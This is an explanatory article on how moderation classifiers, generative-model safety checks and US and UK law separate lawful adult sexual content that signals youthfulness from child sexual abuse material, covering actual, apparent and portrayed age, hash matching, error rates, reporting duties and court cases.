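# How content classifiers and generative models handle adult material that signals youthfulness

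## What counts as adult content that signals youth

Adult content that signals youth is sexual material involving adults who look younger than they are, whose looks or role put them close to 18, or whom a title, script or costume presents as younger. Some of it is lawful, depending on the country. It borders on child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which is illegal and which many services must report to the authorities when they find it. The legal definition of CSAM varies between countries. Services that host sexual material, and companies whose models generate images or text, need a rule for separating the two and must decide how to handle lawful material close to the border.

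Much of the sorting falls to classifiers, which are models that assign content to a category, usually with a score. A classifier works on pixels or words, but the rule behind it may depend on a date of birth, which is in neither. Better training does not remove this problem. Two portraits of one person, taken a week before and a week after an eighteenth birthday, can look the same to software and human reviewers, yet a law based on birth dates treats them differently.

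### Three kinds of age

- Actual age is the real age of the person filmed or photographed, at the time of recording. Someone who is 30 today and was 17 in the recording counts as 17.
- Apparent age is how old a person looks to an observer or an age-estimation model, whatever the actual age. It varies with the observer, and both people and software misjudge it.
- Portrayed age is the age that dialogue, a title, a caption, costume, setting or stated facts give to a person or character.

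A person's actual age, the age they appear to be, and the age a script or caption gives them can easily differ. A performer of 24 may look 17 to one reviewer and 21 to another, in a film whose script makes the character 19. A 16-year-old may look 20 and appear under a caption that gives the age as 21. Sexual material of that 16-year-old is still CSAM, even though everything visible suggests an adult. Countries differ on which of the three ages their laws apply to.

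In practice, one kind of age can also be evidence of another. The *Illegal content judgements guidance* from Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, tells services to infer the age of a person in an image from general appearance and from context such as captions and comments. A caption that gives an age under 18 may therefore be a clue that the person is a minor, or it may be part of a fiction performed by adults, which some rules prohibit even when everyone involved is an adult. A reviewer who has only the file often cannot tell which.

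### Five cases

| Case | Actual age | Apparent age | Portrayed age |
|---|---|---|---|
| A real minor | Under 18 | Any, including adult | Any, including adult |
| A verified adult who looks young | 18 or over, with records | Under 18 or close to it | Adult, or none given |
| A clearly mature adult portrayed as a minor | 18 or over | Clearly adult | Under 18 |
| A photorealistic synthetic person | None | Whatever the image suggests | Only if a prompt, caption or story gives one |
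| A drawn or written character | None | Loose in a drawing, absent in text | Only if the work or its source gives one |

Sexual material showing a real minor is not adult content, and no rule about adult content can make it acceptable. The table includes it because a moderation system has to distinguish it from material showing a verified adult who looks young, and the two files may look the same. The difference is established by a record of the person's age, which the uploader or producer may have but the classifier normally does not.

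A mature-looking adult who plays a minor poses the opposite problem. An age estimator that uses the face will correctly return an adult age. The signal is only in the words, the costume or the setting, so a system that analyzes only images will miss it.

A synthetic person, meaning a figure produced by a generative model, has no birth record, so no document can prove its age. A rule has to rely on the impression the figure gives or on facts stated about it. Ofcom groups AI images that look like photographs or film with photographs, and cartoon-like ones with drawings, which fall under a separate offence. An altered picture of a real child is different because that child has an actual age. The *2025 CyberTipline Report* from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US nonprofit that receives reports of suspected abuse through its CyberTipline, describes offenders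 using AI to turn existing abuse imagery of known victims into new content. "Synthetic" therefore applies only when no real person is in the image.

### One upload through a moderation system

When a user uploads a sexual image of someone who might be 17 or 22, a large platform usually checks it first by hash matching. Software computes a digital fingerprint of the file, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of known illegal files. *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material* (Jasper, 2022) describes this process at Google, where a match means the file is identical or closely similar to a known one. About 90% of the imagery Google reported matched material already identified.

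Hash matching needs no new estimate of age because people made that judgement earlier. NCMEC has analysts review a file at least three times before its hash goes on the list for technology companies. By the end of 2025, it was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies. Google checks each hash again before using it. *Understanding CSAM detection*, from the industry association Tech Coalition, points out that hash matching can't find new material. Companies therefore add classifiers. In the association's 2023 member survey, reported in *An Update on Voluntary Detection of CSAM*, 89% of members used at least one image hash-matcher and 57% used at least one classifier for CSAM without a known hash.

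If the uploaded image matches nothing, a classifier scores it. *Detecting sexually explicit content in the context of the child sexual abuse* (2024) proposes using two models, one to estimate age and one to detect sexually explicit content. Their combined outputs sort an image into CSAM, adult pornography or neutral. The paper concentrates on detecting explicit content and leaves age estimation to other literature, but age estimation is where nearly all the difficulty lies for adult content that signals youth. The system may label an image of a verified adult who looks young as CSAM. Because neither model uses captions, it also labels images of a mature-looking adult portrayed as a minor as ordinary adult pornography.

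The classifier outputs a number, so someone has to choose a threshold, the score or estimated age at which the system acts. An image that crosses this threshold may go to a human reviewer. At Google, trained staff review each newly flagged image before the company reports it. If appearance leaves the age in doubt, a reviewer can use other grounds that Ofcom lists for inferring that a person is under 18: the result of an age check, a statement by the person shown, account information, or a complaint from someone else. Ofcom discounts account information if the person has used the service for more than 18 years, and it warns that going through such data can intrude heavily on privacy.

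The reviewer then leaves the image up, removes it under the site's rules, or removes it and reports it as suspected CSAM. The site may also suspend the account. According to Jasper, Google suspended about 270,000 accounts in the first half of 2022, a period with more than a million reports. Users can appeal, and a member of the child safety team reviews the decision.

### One request through a generative model

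When a user requests an image, there is no file yet to match or score. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes how the company checks such requests. A language model first checks the request against policy, and the service refuses it if it fails. If it passes, a second safety model, which handles both text and images, examines everything going into the image generator, including any picture the user supplied, and can block generation. The same safety model then checks the generated image before the user sees it.

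With generative models, the kinds of age arise in a different order. Portrayed age comes first, in the words of the request. Apparent age exists only once there is an image, and the image can look younger than the prompt described, which is a good reason to check outputs as well as inputs. There is no actual age unless the user has supplied a photograph of a real person. For uploads, OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes hash matching and a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit, so this part of the system resembles a hosting platform's.

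OpenAI says it reports all instances of CSAM to NCMEC, "including uploads and requests", and bans the accounts. A person can therefore be reported even if the model refuses the request and makes no image.

### Counting the errors

Take 1,000 sexual images, of which 10 depict a minor. The base rate, the share of all items that belong to the target category before any flagging, is 1%. The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is general. A classifier flags 49 of the images:

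| | Depicts a minor | Depicts an adult | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 40 | 49 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 950 | 951 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The 40 flagged images of adults are false positives because the system wrongly classified them as depicting minors. The one image of a minor that it classified as adult is a false negative. Recall is the share of images of minors that the system flagged, here 9 out of 10, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged images that actually depict minors, here 9 out of 49, or about 18%. Although the classifier was wrong about only 4% of the adult images, more than four in five of its flags were mistakes.

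The low base rate causes this. If the same classifier scans 1,000 images of which 100 depict a minor, it flags 90 of those along with 36 images of adults, so precision rises to 71%. On general platforms the base rate is far below 1%. Jasper calls CSAM "a very small portion" of what people upload and share through Google, and describes the company's false positive rate as extremely low, without giving a figure. Even a very low rate can produce many wrong flags when nearly everything a system scans is innocent. Hash matching and human review keep many of those flags out of reports.

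Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose a stricter setting flags only 6 images of minors and 10 of adults. Precision doubles to about 38%, but recall falls to 60%, and the system misses four images of minors instead of one. The two errors also cause different kinds of harm. The Washington Times (2026), reporting on complaints about poor reports from technology companies, notes that a missed case hurts victims, while false positives send investigators after bogus leads.

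An average also hides which adults are wrongly flagged. Suppose 50 of the 990 adults look young, and 35 of the 40 false positives are among them. The system then wrongly flags 70% of young-looking adults and about 0.5% of the rest. A service that reports only the 4% average omits the error rate for young-looking adults, the group that matters most here.

These measures depend on what the classifier is meant to detect. If a site also prohibits adult content that signals youth, a flag on one of those 35 images may be correct under the site's rule but a false positive for CSAM. This does little harm as long as the service keeps the two findings separate when it acts on them.

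### Removing a file and reporting it

Services may remove lawful material under their own rules. In the UK, Ofcom's *Volume 5 illegal harms consultation* says that they are free to go beyond the law as long as their terms of service make this clear. A report to the authorities, by contrast, alleges a serious crime and can bring a named user to the attention of the police.

In the United States, a provider must report when it has actual knowledge of facts that show an "apparent violation" of the CSAM laws, according to the U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers* (2022). The section does not require anyone to scan for such facts. A provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report faces a fine, which Congress raised in 2024. The maximum for a first failure is $850,000 for providers with at least 100 million monthly users and $600,000 for smaller ones, according to the amendments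 listed in *Reporting requirements of providers* on the legal database Counsel Stack. After reporting, the provider must preserve the contents of the report for a year.

The UK long had no equivalent, and some services removed illegal material without the police learning of it. Since 7 April 2026, user-to-user services have had to report what they detect to the National Crime Agency, unless they already report it to a foreign body such as NCMEC. Ofcom's *Duty to report child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA) content* says the change was made because removal alone loses the chance to find the offender and protect the child. Reporting false information under the same regime is a criminal offence.

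The judgment of age therefore affects whether an image is reported as well as whether it stays up. Engadget, summarising a 2022 New York Times investigation, explains that Facebook may remove sexual images of adults that break its rules but does not report them to outside authorities, while it sends suspected images of children to NCMEC. *Adults or Sexually Abused Minors?* (Keller, 2022), the investigation itself, found that Facebook's parent company, Meta, told moderators to treat a person of uncertain age as an adult, out of concern about false accusations. If a moderator following that instruction wrongly treats a child as an adult, the image can be removed without being reported.

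Age records can change how a service handles the same image. In the earlier example of the young-looking performer, a site that prohibits such material can remove the file and has no reason to report it if it holds reliable proof that she was 24. If it has no such proof and a reasonable person would take her for under 18, Ofcom tells the service to treat the image as showing a child, which in the UK leads to a report.

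Human review also affects what police can do after a report. US police don't need a warrant to repeat a search that a private company has already made, provided they go no further than the company did. Techdirt describes how courts apply this doctrine to CyberTipline reports. The doctrine gives platforms a practical reason to have a person view a file before reporting it.

### The order of decisions

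A service that has to draw this line does best to start with the minimum that the law requires it to prohibit where it operates. It needs to find out where the law depends on the actual age of the person filmed, as in much of US law, and where looking or pretending to be underage is enough. Only then can it decide whether to restrict more than the law requires, though the hosting platforms and payment networks it relies on may partly make that choice for it. Next, it has to write a rule that both reviewers and models can apply. How well people and software judge age limits what the rule can achieve, and so affects the threshold and the default for people whose age nobody can determine. Generative models need a version of the rule that works without an actual age. Testing and auditing come last, and the results may lead the service to revise the wording or the threshold.

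## United States law and the age of the person filmed

United States federal law on CSAM, which the statutes still call "child pornography", depends mainly on whether a real person under 18 took part in making the image. Under that test, a sexually explicit film of a 16-year-old is illegal even if the person looks like an adult, while one of a 24-year-old who looks 16 is lawful unless it is obscene. In 1996 Congress tried to extend the law to people who only appeared or were portrayed to be under 18. The Supreme Court struck down those provisions in 2002, and a year later Congress brought parts of them back through narrower rules on computer images, advertising and obscenity.

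### Ferber and the child in front of the camera

The First Amendment protects most sexual material that adults make for other adults. It doesn't protect obscenity, but the test for obscenity is demanding. Under *Miller v. California* (1973), a prosecutor has to show that a work, taken as a whole, appeals to a prurient interest, that it depicts sexual conduct in a patently offensive way by community standards, and that it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

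*New York v. Ferber* (1982) removed images of real children from that test. Police had arrested a man for selling two films of boys to an undercover officer, under a New York law that banned such films whether or not they were obscene. The state's highest court thought the law too broad because it could reach medical and educational works. The Supreme Court disagreed, for reasons summarized in a later appeals ruling, Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026). The Court held that preventing the sexual exploitation of children is an interest of the highest importance. It reasoned that a film permanently records what happened to the child, that each new viewing adds to the harm, and that sales give people a motive to make more. It considered the value of such films "exceedingly modest".

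These reasons concern the child who was filmed, and *Ferber* treated a young-looking adult as a lawful alternative to a child performer. The Court wrote that if a work needed a youthful character for literary or artistic reasons, the producer could cast someone over the legal age who looked younger.

The same reasoning applies to possession. *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) held that a state can't punish someone for keeping obscene films at home, but in *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) the Court let states punish home possession of pornographic images of real children. The Court said Ohio was trying to protect the victims and destroy the market for their exploitation, whereas Georgia had been trying to control people's private thoughts.

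### Why the 1996 law fell

The Child Pornography Prevention Act of 1996 widened the federal definition of child pornography, and two of its additions did not require a real minor. One covered any image that "is, or appears to be, of a minor" engaging in sexually explicit conduct, so apparent age was enough. The other covered any sexually explicit image advertised, presented or described in a way that "conveys the impression" of showing a minor, which extended the definition to portrayed age, at least when the portrayal was in the marketing. The Free Speech Coalition, a trade association for the adult industry, joined a publisher, a painter of nudes and a photographer in challenging both provisions.

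The official summary of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ashcroft, Attorney General, et al. v. Free Speech Coalition et al* (2002) lists using "youthful-looking adults" and computer imaging as ways to make the images that the first provision banned. The Court found that the ban fitted neither of the categories that the government could lawfully prohibit. It was not a ban on obscenity, because it applied regardless of how a work presented the sexual activity or what value the work had. The Court reasoned that pictures of people who appear to be 17 do not always offend community standards, and that teenage sexuality has been a theme of art and literature for centuries. FIRE's *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*, a summary from a free-speech organisation, gives *Traffic* and *American Beauty* as examples of films that the ban would have endangered. Anyone who owned such a film could have faced severe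 punishment because of a single explicit scene.

Nor did *Ferber* support the ban. If every performer is an adult, the film is not a record of child abuse, and selling it does not pay anyone to abuse a child. The government offered four other justifications, and the Court rejected each:

- Offenders could use the images to seduce children. The Court answered that the government can't ban speech fit for adults because it might reach a child.
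- The images might encourage people to abuse children. The Court found only a remote connection between the two, and said that a tendency to encourage crime is not enough.
- Banning substitutes would shrink the market for real abuse images. The Court thought the opposite more plausible, since few producers would risk prosecution for abusing a child if a fictional image would do.
- Prosecutors would struggle to tell real images from imitations. The Court replied that the government may not suppress lawful speech as a means of suppressing unlawful speech.

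The "conveys the impression" provision failed because it punished people for how others had marketed a film. Once a distributor had marketed a film as showing a minor, anyone who later possessed it was guilty, even a buyer who knew that the performers were adults.

The justices disagreed far more about computer images than about adult performers. Seven of the nine voted against the ban on young-looking adults, including Justice O'Connor, who would have upheld the ban on computer-generated images by reading "appears to be" as "virtually indistinguishable from". Chief Justice Rehnquist, in an opinion that Justice Scalia mostly joined, would have upheld the whole law by reading it narrowly. On his reading, it covered only hard-core depictions, not adult actors merely suggesting sex in a mainstream film, and the marketing provision applied only to those who did the marketing. O'Connor and Rehnquist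 both worried that computer images would soon pass for photographs. Justice Thomas voted with the majority, but wrote that the government might one day have a compelling reason for a narrow ban if technology ever made it impossible to prove that a child was real.

The dissenters predicted the technology more accurately than the majority did. But their argument is much weaker for filmed adults, because someone can prove an adult performer's date of birth.

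### What Congress put back in 2003

The PROTECT Act of 2003 replaced the two provisions that the Supreme Court had struck down and added an obscenity offence. All the provisions below require that the defendant acted knowingly and that there was a link to interstate commerce. Use of the internet normally satisfies the second requirement.

| Provision | What prosecutors must show about the material | Does it need a real minor? |
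|---|---|---|
| Real minors, § 2256(8)(A) | Making it involved a person under 18 engaging in sexually explicit conduct | Yes |
| Computer images, § 2256(8)(B) | It is a digital or computer-generated image that is, or is indistinguishable from, one of a minor engaging in such conduct | No, though the defendant can win by proving that no real minor was used |
| Altered images, § 2256(8)(C) | Someone made or changed it so that an identifiable minor appears to engage in such conduct | Yes, a recognisable one |
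| Pandering, § 2252A(a)(3)(B) | Someone offered or sought it as showing a real minor, or as an obscene depiction of a minor | No |
| Obscene depictions, § 1466A(a)(1) | It depicts a minor engaging in such conduct and is obscene | No |
| Graphic depictions, § 1466A(a)(2) | It appears to show a minor in certain graphic acts and lacks serious value | No |

The first three rows are definitions, and separate sections make it a crime to produce, distribute, receive or possess material that meets those definitions. The rule on altered images dates from 1996, and the challengers in *Ashcroft* did not challenge it. It also protects people who are now adults, because the text on GovInfo, the US government's publishing site, defines an "identifiable minor" to include a person "whose image as a minor was used" to make the picture. A user who uploads a childhood photograph of a 30-year-old to an image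 model therefore can't rely on that person's present age.

The law now uses the word "indistinguishable" where it previously used "appears to be". The definition, as reprinted by CustomsMobile, begins with "virtually indistinguishable", much as O'Connor had proposed. An image meets it if an ordinary person would conclude that it shows an actual minor engaged in the conduct. Drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings are exempt.

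An ordinary digital video of a young-looking adult is also a "digital image", so on a literal reading the computer-image rule could cover it. The protection for such a video is a defence in section 2252A(c), which requires the defendant to prove either that the people shown were real and each was an adult at the time of production, or that no actual minor was used. The second option does not apply to altured images of identifiable minors. The defendant must give notice at least 14 days before trial, including the substance of any expert evidence. The 1996 law had a weaker defence that did not cover possession or purely computer-made images, and in *Ashcroft* the Court saw serious constitutional difficulties in making a defendant prove that speech was lawful. Congress later extended the defence to both but left the burden of proof on the defendant, so the objection still stands in part.

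The Supreme Court held in 1994 that prosecutors must prove a distributor knew the performer was a minor. But most federal courts do not let producers who filmed a 17-year-old argue in their defense that she seemed older or said she was 18.

### Marketing an adult as a child

The pandering offence punishes what a person says about material. It applies to anyone who advertises, promotes, presents, distributes or solicits material in a way that reflects a belief, or is meant to make someone else believe, that it shows a real minor or is an obscene depiction of a minor. The material need not match the description or even exist.

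In *United States v. Williams* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the 2003 offence by seven votes to two. Justice Scalia's majority opinion treated it as a ban on offers and requests for illegal transactions, which the First Amendment does not protect. The earlier "conveys the impression" rule had made the film illegal for everyone who later held it, whereas the 2003 offence applies only to the person who makes or answers the offer or request. Justice Souter, dissenting with Justice Ginsburg, objected that prosecutors could now punish people for offering material that *Ashcroft* had declared lawful.

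In practice, the offence covers false claims of fact but not open fiction. A seller who lists a video of a 24-year-old as showing a real 15-year-old commits the crime, even though the video is lawful to own. A studio that casts the same performer as a high-school student, in a film everyone understands to be acted, does not commit it by presenting the film as fiction. Scalia wrote that simulated material would remain available so long as people offered and sought it as simulated. User captions are much harder to classify, because a few words under an upload often don't show whether the uploader is stating a fact or playing a part.

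### The obscenity route

Section 1466A avoids the problem in *Ashcroft* by requiring obscenity. Its first branch covers any obscene visual depiction, including a drawing or cartoon, of a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct. The statute expressly provides that the minor need not exist. The second branch drops the full *Miller* test and covers an image that "is, or appears to be" of a minor in certain graphic acts, if the image lacks serious value. In 2008, a federal trial court in Iowa held that this branch was too broad, for much the same reason as the 1996 law.

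Prosecutors have used the first branch against drawings with no real or realistic person in them. Hall and Carpenter (2026), in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, asked the Supreme Court in March to take the case of a man convicted over a hand-drawn cartoon. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the Midwest, had rejected his argument that his case was different because the child was fictional, reasoning that the First Amendment does not protect obscene images of real or fictional children.

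Ordinary obscenity law applies to pornography with adult performers, and a jury may consider a storyline that presents the performer as a child. Both branches of section 1466A cover only visual depictions, so written stories and chatbot replies fall under general obscenity law.

### Records that prove a performer's age

Because actual age decides so much, Congress also requires producers to document it. Section 2257, which dates from 1988, applies to anyone who produces images of actual sexually explicit conduct. For each performer, the producer has to:

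- examine an identity document and record the person's legal name and date of birth
- record any other names the performer has used, including stage names
- keep the records and make them available for inspection
- put a notice on every copy saying where the records are.

Section 2257A sets similar rules for simulated conduct, with lighter requirements for producers who already keep such records in the normal course of business. Failing to keep the records is a crime even when every performer was an adult. A site that only stores or transmits what users upload is not a "producer" under the statute, and removing some uploads does not make it one. As a result, many of the sites where proof of age is most needed have no federal duty to collect it.

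The duty to check and file performers' identity papers applies whether the performer is 19 or 60. In 2009 the Free Speech Coalition, along with photographers, filmmakers and sex educators, challenged this in federal court in Pennsylvania, arguing that keeping papers for people whom nobody could mistake for children did nothing to protect children. In 2016 the Third Circuit, the regional appeals court, held that the rules single out speech for its content, so the government had to show that no less restrictive rule would achieve its purpose. The court also struck down warrantless inspections. In 2020 it ruled for individual plaintiffs on their own work but left the statutes in force for others.

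The plaintiffs' argument was strong for performers aged 60, but it weakens quickly as performers get younger. A rule exempting people who "plainly look adult" would still require the judgement of appearance that the records are meant to replace. For performers in their late teens and early twenties, a birth date on file is the only one of these safeguards that doesn't depend on someone judging how old they look.

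### A prosecution that a birth date ended

A case in Puerto Rico shows how much a performer's birth date can matter. The defendant's lawyer described it in The Federal Lawyer (2010). His client, who lived in New York, had bought several pornographic DVDs at a flea market in Venezuela, believing that they featured only adults. When he passed through San Juan on his way home, a customs officer searched his backpack. The officer, two federal agents and two pediatricians concluded that the performer in one film was a minor, and prosecutors charged him with possessing and transporting child pornography.

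He faced five to 20 years in prison. As a permanent resident of the United States, he also faced deportation, and if he stayed he would have had to register as a sex offender.

The defence team easily found the performer because the disc carried her website address. She was then 23 and had been 19 when she made the film. At trial, a pediatrician testified for the government that she was "100 percent sure" the performer was underage. The defence called the performer as its first witness. She identified herself in the film, gave her date of birth and produced documents to prove it. The government asked for a recess before cross-examining her, and then moved to dismiss the charges.

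Five people, two of them doctors, judged her age by her appearance, and all five were wrong. One case can't show how often such experts err, but it does show that a confident judgment of age can't replace a document. The defendant was also lucky that the performer had a public career, answered a message and was willing to testify. If she had been untraceable, the jury would have had to weigh an expert's certainty against a buyer's belief that she was an adult.

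A hosting service that gets no proof of age from the uploader can only estimate the performer's age from appearance. That kind of estimate was wrong in the San Juan case, and the hosting service does not have the performer there to correct it.

### Anderegg and images with no child behind them

When the person in an image is synthetic, no testimony or passport can establish their age. In the main current case, the government says Steven Anderegg used the image generator Stable Diffusion on his laptop to make photorealistic sexual images of young children, and sent some of them to a minor through Instagram. Meta reported the message to NCMEC in October 2023. Prosecutors relied on section 1466A and charged him with producing and distributing obscene images, transferring them to a minor under 16, and possessing them. They conceded that the images do not show an actual child and that nobody can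 link them to one.

The trial judge dismissed only the possession charge. On 25 August 2026 the Seventh Circuit, whose rulings bind federal courts in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, affirmed that dismissal. In *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, Judge Lee (2026) explained that the court had "some concerns" about the distinctions in the older cases but was not free to change them.

The court reasoned that because *Stanley* protects keeping obscene material at home, as Anderegg allegedly did, the government could win only by showing that *Osborne*'s exception for images of real children should also cover synthetic ones. The government argued that synthetic images help offenders groom children, make abuse seem normal, sustain the market for real abuse images and hamper prosecutions. The court found that *Ashcroft* had already rejected all of these arguments. It noted that the Supreme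 Court had left room for stronger evidence linking such images to abuse, but the government had largely repeated its old brief.

Two of the three judges wrote in a concurrence (copy at Law.co) that they would welcome guidance from the Supreme Court. They noted that researchers had found hundreds of CSAM images in a major dataset used to train image generators, which the justices had not considered in 2002. If demand for synthetic images creates demand for real ones as training material, *Osborne*'s concern about the market applies again. The record in the case did not contain enough evidence to decide whether this happens. In November, Calvert's *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* (2026) also called on the Supreme Court to clarify the law on virtual CSAM.

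The ruling is narrow, and the production, distribution and transfer charges remain. The right in *Stanley* covers possessing the material at home and does not extend to selling, sending or transporting it, so a company that hosts or generates images for others cannot rely on it.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including realistic AI forgeries, with heavier penalties when the person is a minor. Since May 2026, covered platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The law protects real people, so it doesn't settle how to treat a fictional figure who resembles nobody.

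### What a US service must prohibit and what it may host

A service that follows federal law has to keep out:

- sexually explicit images of anyone who was under 18 at the time of recording, however old the person looks and whatever the caption says
- images altered or generated so that an identifiable minor appears in sexual conduct
- photorealistic computer images that an ordinary viewer would take for a real minor in such conduct
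- offers and requests that present material as showing a real minor, even if the people in it are adults
- obscene visual depictions of minors, including drawings.

Section 230, the law that shields websites from most lawsuits over what their users post, does not protect them from federal criminal charges. The relevant crimes require knowledge, so a service that has reviewed a file and left it up is more exposed to prosecution than one that has never seen it. The offences a service must report to NCMEC include those in section 2252A but not those in section 1466A, so a photorealistic image may require a report when an obscene drawing does not.

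A US service may host sexual material in which an adult looks 16 or plays a teenager, as long as the material isn't obscene and nobody presents it as showing a real minor. It may also refuse to host any such material. Federal law is little help when the service doesn't know where a file came from. A service with users abroad also has to consider the laws of countries that prohibit sexual material if the person in it looks or pretends to be under 18.

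The law is less settled for synthetic people. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the 2003 rule on "indistinguishable" images can constitutionally cover an image that involved no real child and isn't obscene. The defence for images made without "any actual minor" may not be simple to use, because a prosecutor could argue that images from a model trained on abuse images, or on ordinary photographs of children, were made using actual minors. A company that generates images to test its own model has no clear exemption from these laws.

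*Anderegg* also leaves open how the law applies to a synthetic figure who might be 17 or 20, which is the most important question for adult content that signals youth. The government described the children in those images as prepubescent, so nobody had to argue about their age. A synthetic figure has no actual age, so when its apparent age is ambiguous, the test becomes what an ordinary viewer would conclude. US law rejected apparent age as the test for filmed adults in 2002, but the current statute still uses it for photorealistic synthetic figures.

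## Laws that turn on how old someone looks or pretends to be

Since 6 November 2026, it has been a crime in England and Wales to possess or publish pornography that explicitly shows sexual activity in which someone looks under 16 or pretends to be, even if every performer is an adult. A passport showing that the performer was 24 is not conclusive. In the United States, the *Ashcroft* ruling stopped Congress from imposing a similar ban. Several other countries also consider apparent or portrayed age, but they differ on the age limit, how certain an observer has to be, and whether a performer's birth date can make the image legal.

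### The elements of section 67H

Parliament created the offence in section 107 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which adds section 67H to the Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008. The offence took effect after Royal Assent. The Ministry of Justice's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a guidance page from October, gave the start date and told people to delete such images before then, because possession is a continuing act. IBTimes UK's *UK Criminalises Possession of Certain Porn Images Today* (2026) reported the change on the day it took effect, and Powell, in *MOJ circular*, relayed the ministry's notice that section 107 was in force.

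Prosecutors have to show that the defendant possessed or published an image that meets these conditions:

- The image is pornographic, meaning that one must reasonably assume that someone produced it solely or principally for sexual arousal.
- It portrays, in an explicit and realistic way, one person engaged in sexual activity with another.
- Both people are real.
- At least one of them is under 16, or is pretending to be.

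For all but the first condition, the test is what a reasonable person would think after considering the image and any sound or information associated with it. Prosecutors therefore don't have to prove anyone's actual age. A film can fall within the offence because a 24-year-old performer looks 15, even if nobody in it mentions an age. If she looks a little older, the film can still qualify because the script or title makes her character 15.

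For a possession charge, the court considers only the associated sound and information that the defendant possesses, and for a publication charge, only what the defendant published with the image. The same video can therefore be illegal for a seller whose product page gives the character's age as 15, and legal for someone who has only the file, if nothing in the file suggests that age. A comment that a stranger adds below an upload probably does not count against the uploader, who did not publish it.

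The offence requires an image of two people, so it does not cover an image of one person alone or a written story. However, text that accompanies an image can supply the age.

### Fanciful pretence and the school uniform

A person does not count as pretending to be under 16 if it is "fanciful" that they really are under 16 in the way they pretend to be. *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), a human rights memorandum that the Home Office, Ministry of Justice and Department for Transport wrote while the bill was before Parliament, gives two examples. Officials said the offence would not cover an adult who dresses as a baby, because the behaviour is legal in real life and does not sexualise children. The government also does not intend it to cover someone who is clearly an adult and whose only sign of childhood is a school uniform.

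Under the exclusion, portraying a performer as a minor matters only when the performer looks young enough for the portrayal to be plausible. If a performer is obviously 45, no title or line of dialogue makes it believable that he is 14, so an image of a clearly mature adult portrayed as a minor will usually fall outside section 67H.

The hard cases involve performers who look about 18 to 22. Some 15-year-olds look that old, so it is not absurd to think that such a performer might be 15. If the scene also has a uniform, a bedroom set and a script about homework, the uniform is no longer the only marker. *FSC Publishes Guidance on New UK Pornography Laws*, from the Free Speech Coalition, the US trade association that brought the *Ashcroft* case, calls the law vague and its lines "somewhat arbitrary". That complaint is fair for performers in this age range, because neither the statute nor the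 memorandum gives a number of markers or an apparent age at which a pretence becomes fanciful.

To apply this test, a service needs to estimate how old the person looks and determine what the words and setting imply.

### Why proof of age is not a defence

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* provides these defences:

| Defence | Possession | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate reason | For having the image | For publishing it to the people who received it |
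| No knowledge | The person had not seen the image and had no cause to suspect what it was | The same |
| Unsolicited image | The person did not ask for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time | Not available |
| Took part in the act | Nobody suffered non-consensual harm and neither participant was under 16 | The same, and the person sent the image only to the other participant |

The defendant must prove the defence on the balance of probabilities. The maximum sentence is three years for possession and five for publication. The Director of Public Prosecutions, the head of the prosecution service, must consent to a prosecution. Films that the British Board of Film Classification (BBFC) has classified are exempt, unless someone has extracted a scene for sexual arousal.

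Only the defence for participants depends on anyone's actual age. A couple can keep a video in which one of them plays a 15-year-old, as long as both were at least 16 and nobody was harmed. If either was 16 or 17, the video would still be CSAM under older law. A studio that sells a film with the same story has no equivalent defence, even if it has a passport on file for each performer.

Publishing the performer's age with the film could help, because a reasonable person who reads that she is 24 is less likely to think she is a child, but it does not change whether she is pretending to be one. In the Puerto Rico prosecution described earlier, evidence of the performer's birth date ended the case. In England, the same evidence would defeat a charge of possessing CSAM but might not defeat a charge under section 67H.

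### What the offence means for services

Parliament made section 67H a priority offence under the Online Safety Act 2023. Services in scope can't wait for complaints, because they have "positive duties to identify and remove such illegal content", according to the departments' memorandum. Providers that only transmit, cache or host what users upload have some protection from prosecution, but this doesn't remove the duties that Ofcom enforces.

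The offence is in Schedule 7 of the 2023 Act, alongside extreme pornography. The child sexual abuse offences that trigger reports to the National Crime Agency are in Schedule 6. A service that finds a film of a verified 24-year-old pretending to be 15 therefore has to remove it but does not have to report it. If the service has no proof of her age and she looks under 18, it has to report the film as suspected CSAM.

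In late October, the Free Speech Coalition was still expecting detailed guidance from Ofcom. It warned members that anyone whose material is accessible in the UK could face liability, though people and businesses based there were likely at greatest immediate risk.

### Bertin's wider version

The offence began as a broader proposal from Baroness Bertin, a Conservative peer who led the government's review of pornography. She wanted to amend the Protection of Children Act 1978, the main English law on indecent images of children. Her text would have added "a person who appears to be or is implied to be a child" wherever the Act referred to taking or making such an image of a child. Courts would have considered the image's description, sounds and setting, any narrative it belonged to, and the conduct and appearance of the people in it.

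Bertin's first version, printed in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, would also have made it a crime to produce or distribute writing, images or audio that "glorifies, advocates or counsels" illegal sexual activity with someone under 18. Justice minister Baroness Levitt declined to support Bertin's amendments at that stage, according to *Peers*, a report by the Christian Institute, a campaign group. Bertin then proposed a shorter text that dropped the part on written material, according to Parallel Parliament. The Lords added this version to the bill as Amendment 265.

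The Commons rejected it in April 2026 and offered the present offence in its place. The two differ in ways that matter to anyone applying them:

| | Bertin's Amendment 265 | Section 67H |
|---|---|---|
| Age limit | 18 | 16 |
| What has to be in the image | Anything indecent, including one person alone | Explicit, realistic sexual activity between two people |
| Who counts | Anyone who appears or is implied to be a child | Anyone a reasonable person would think is, or is pretending to be, under 16 |
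| Fanciful pretence | No exclusion | Excluded |
| Where it sits | With offences against real children | With extreme pornography |

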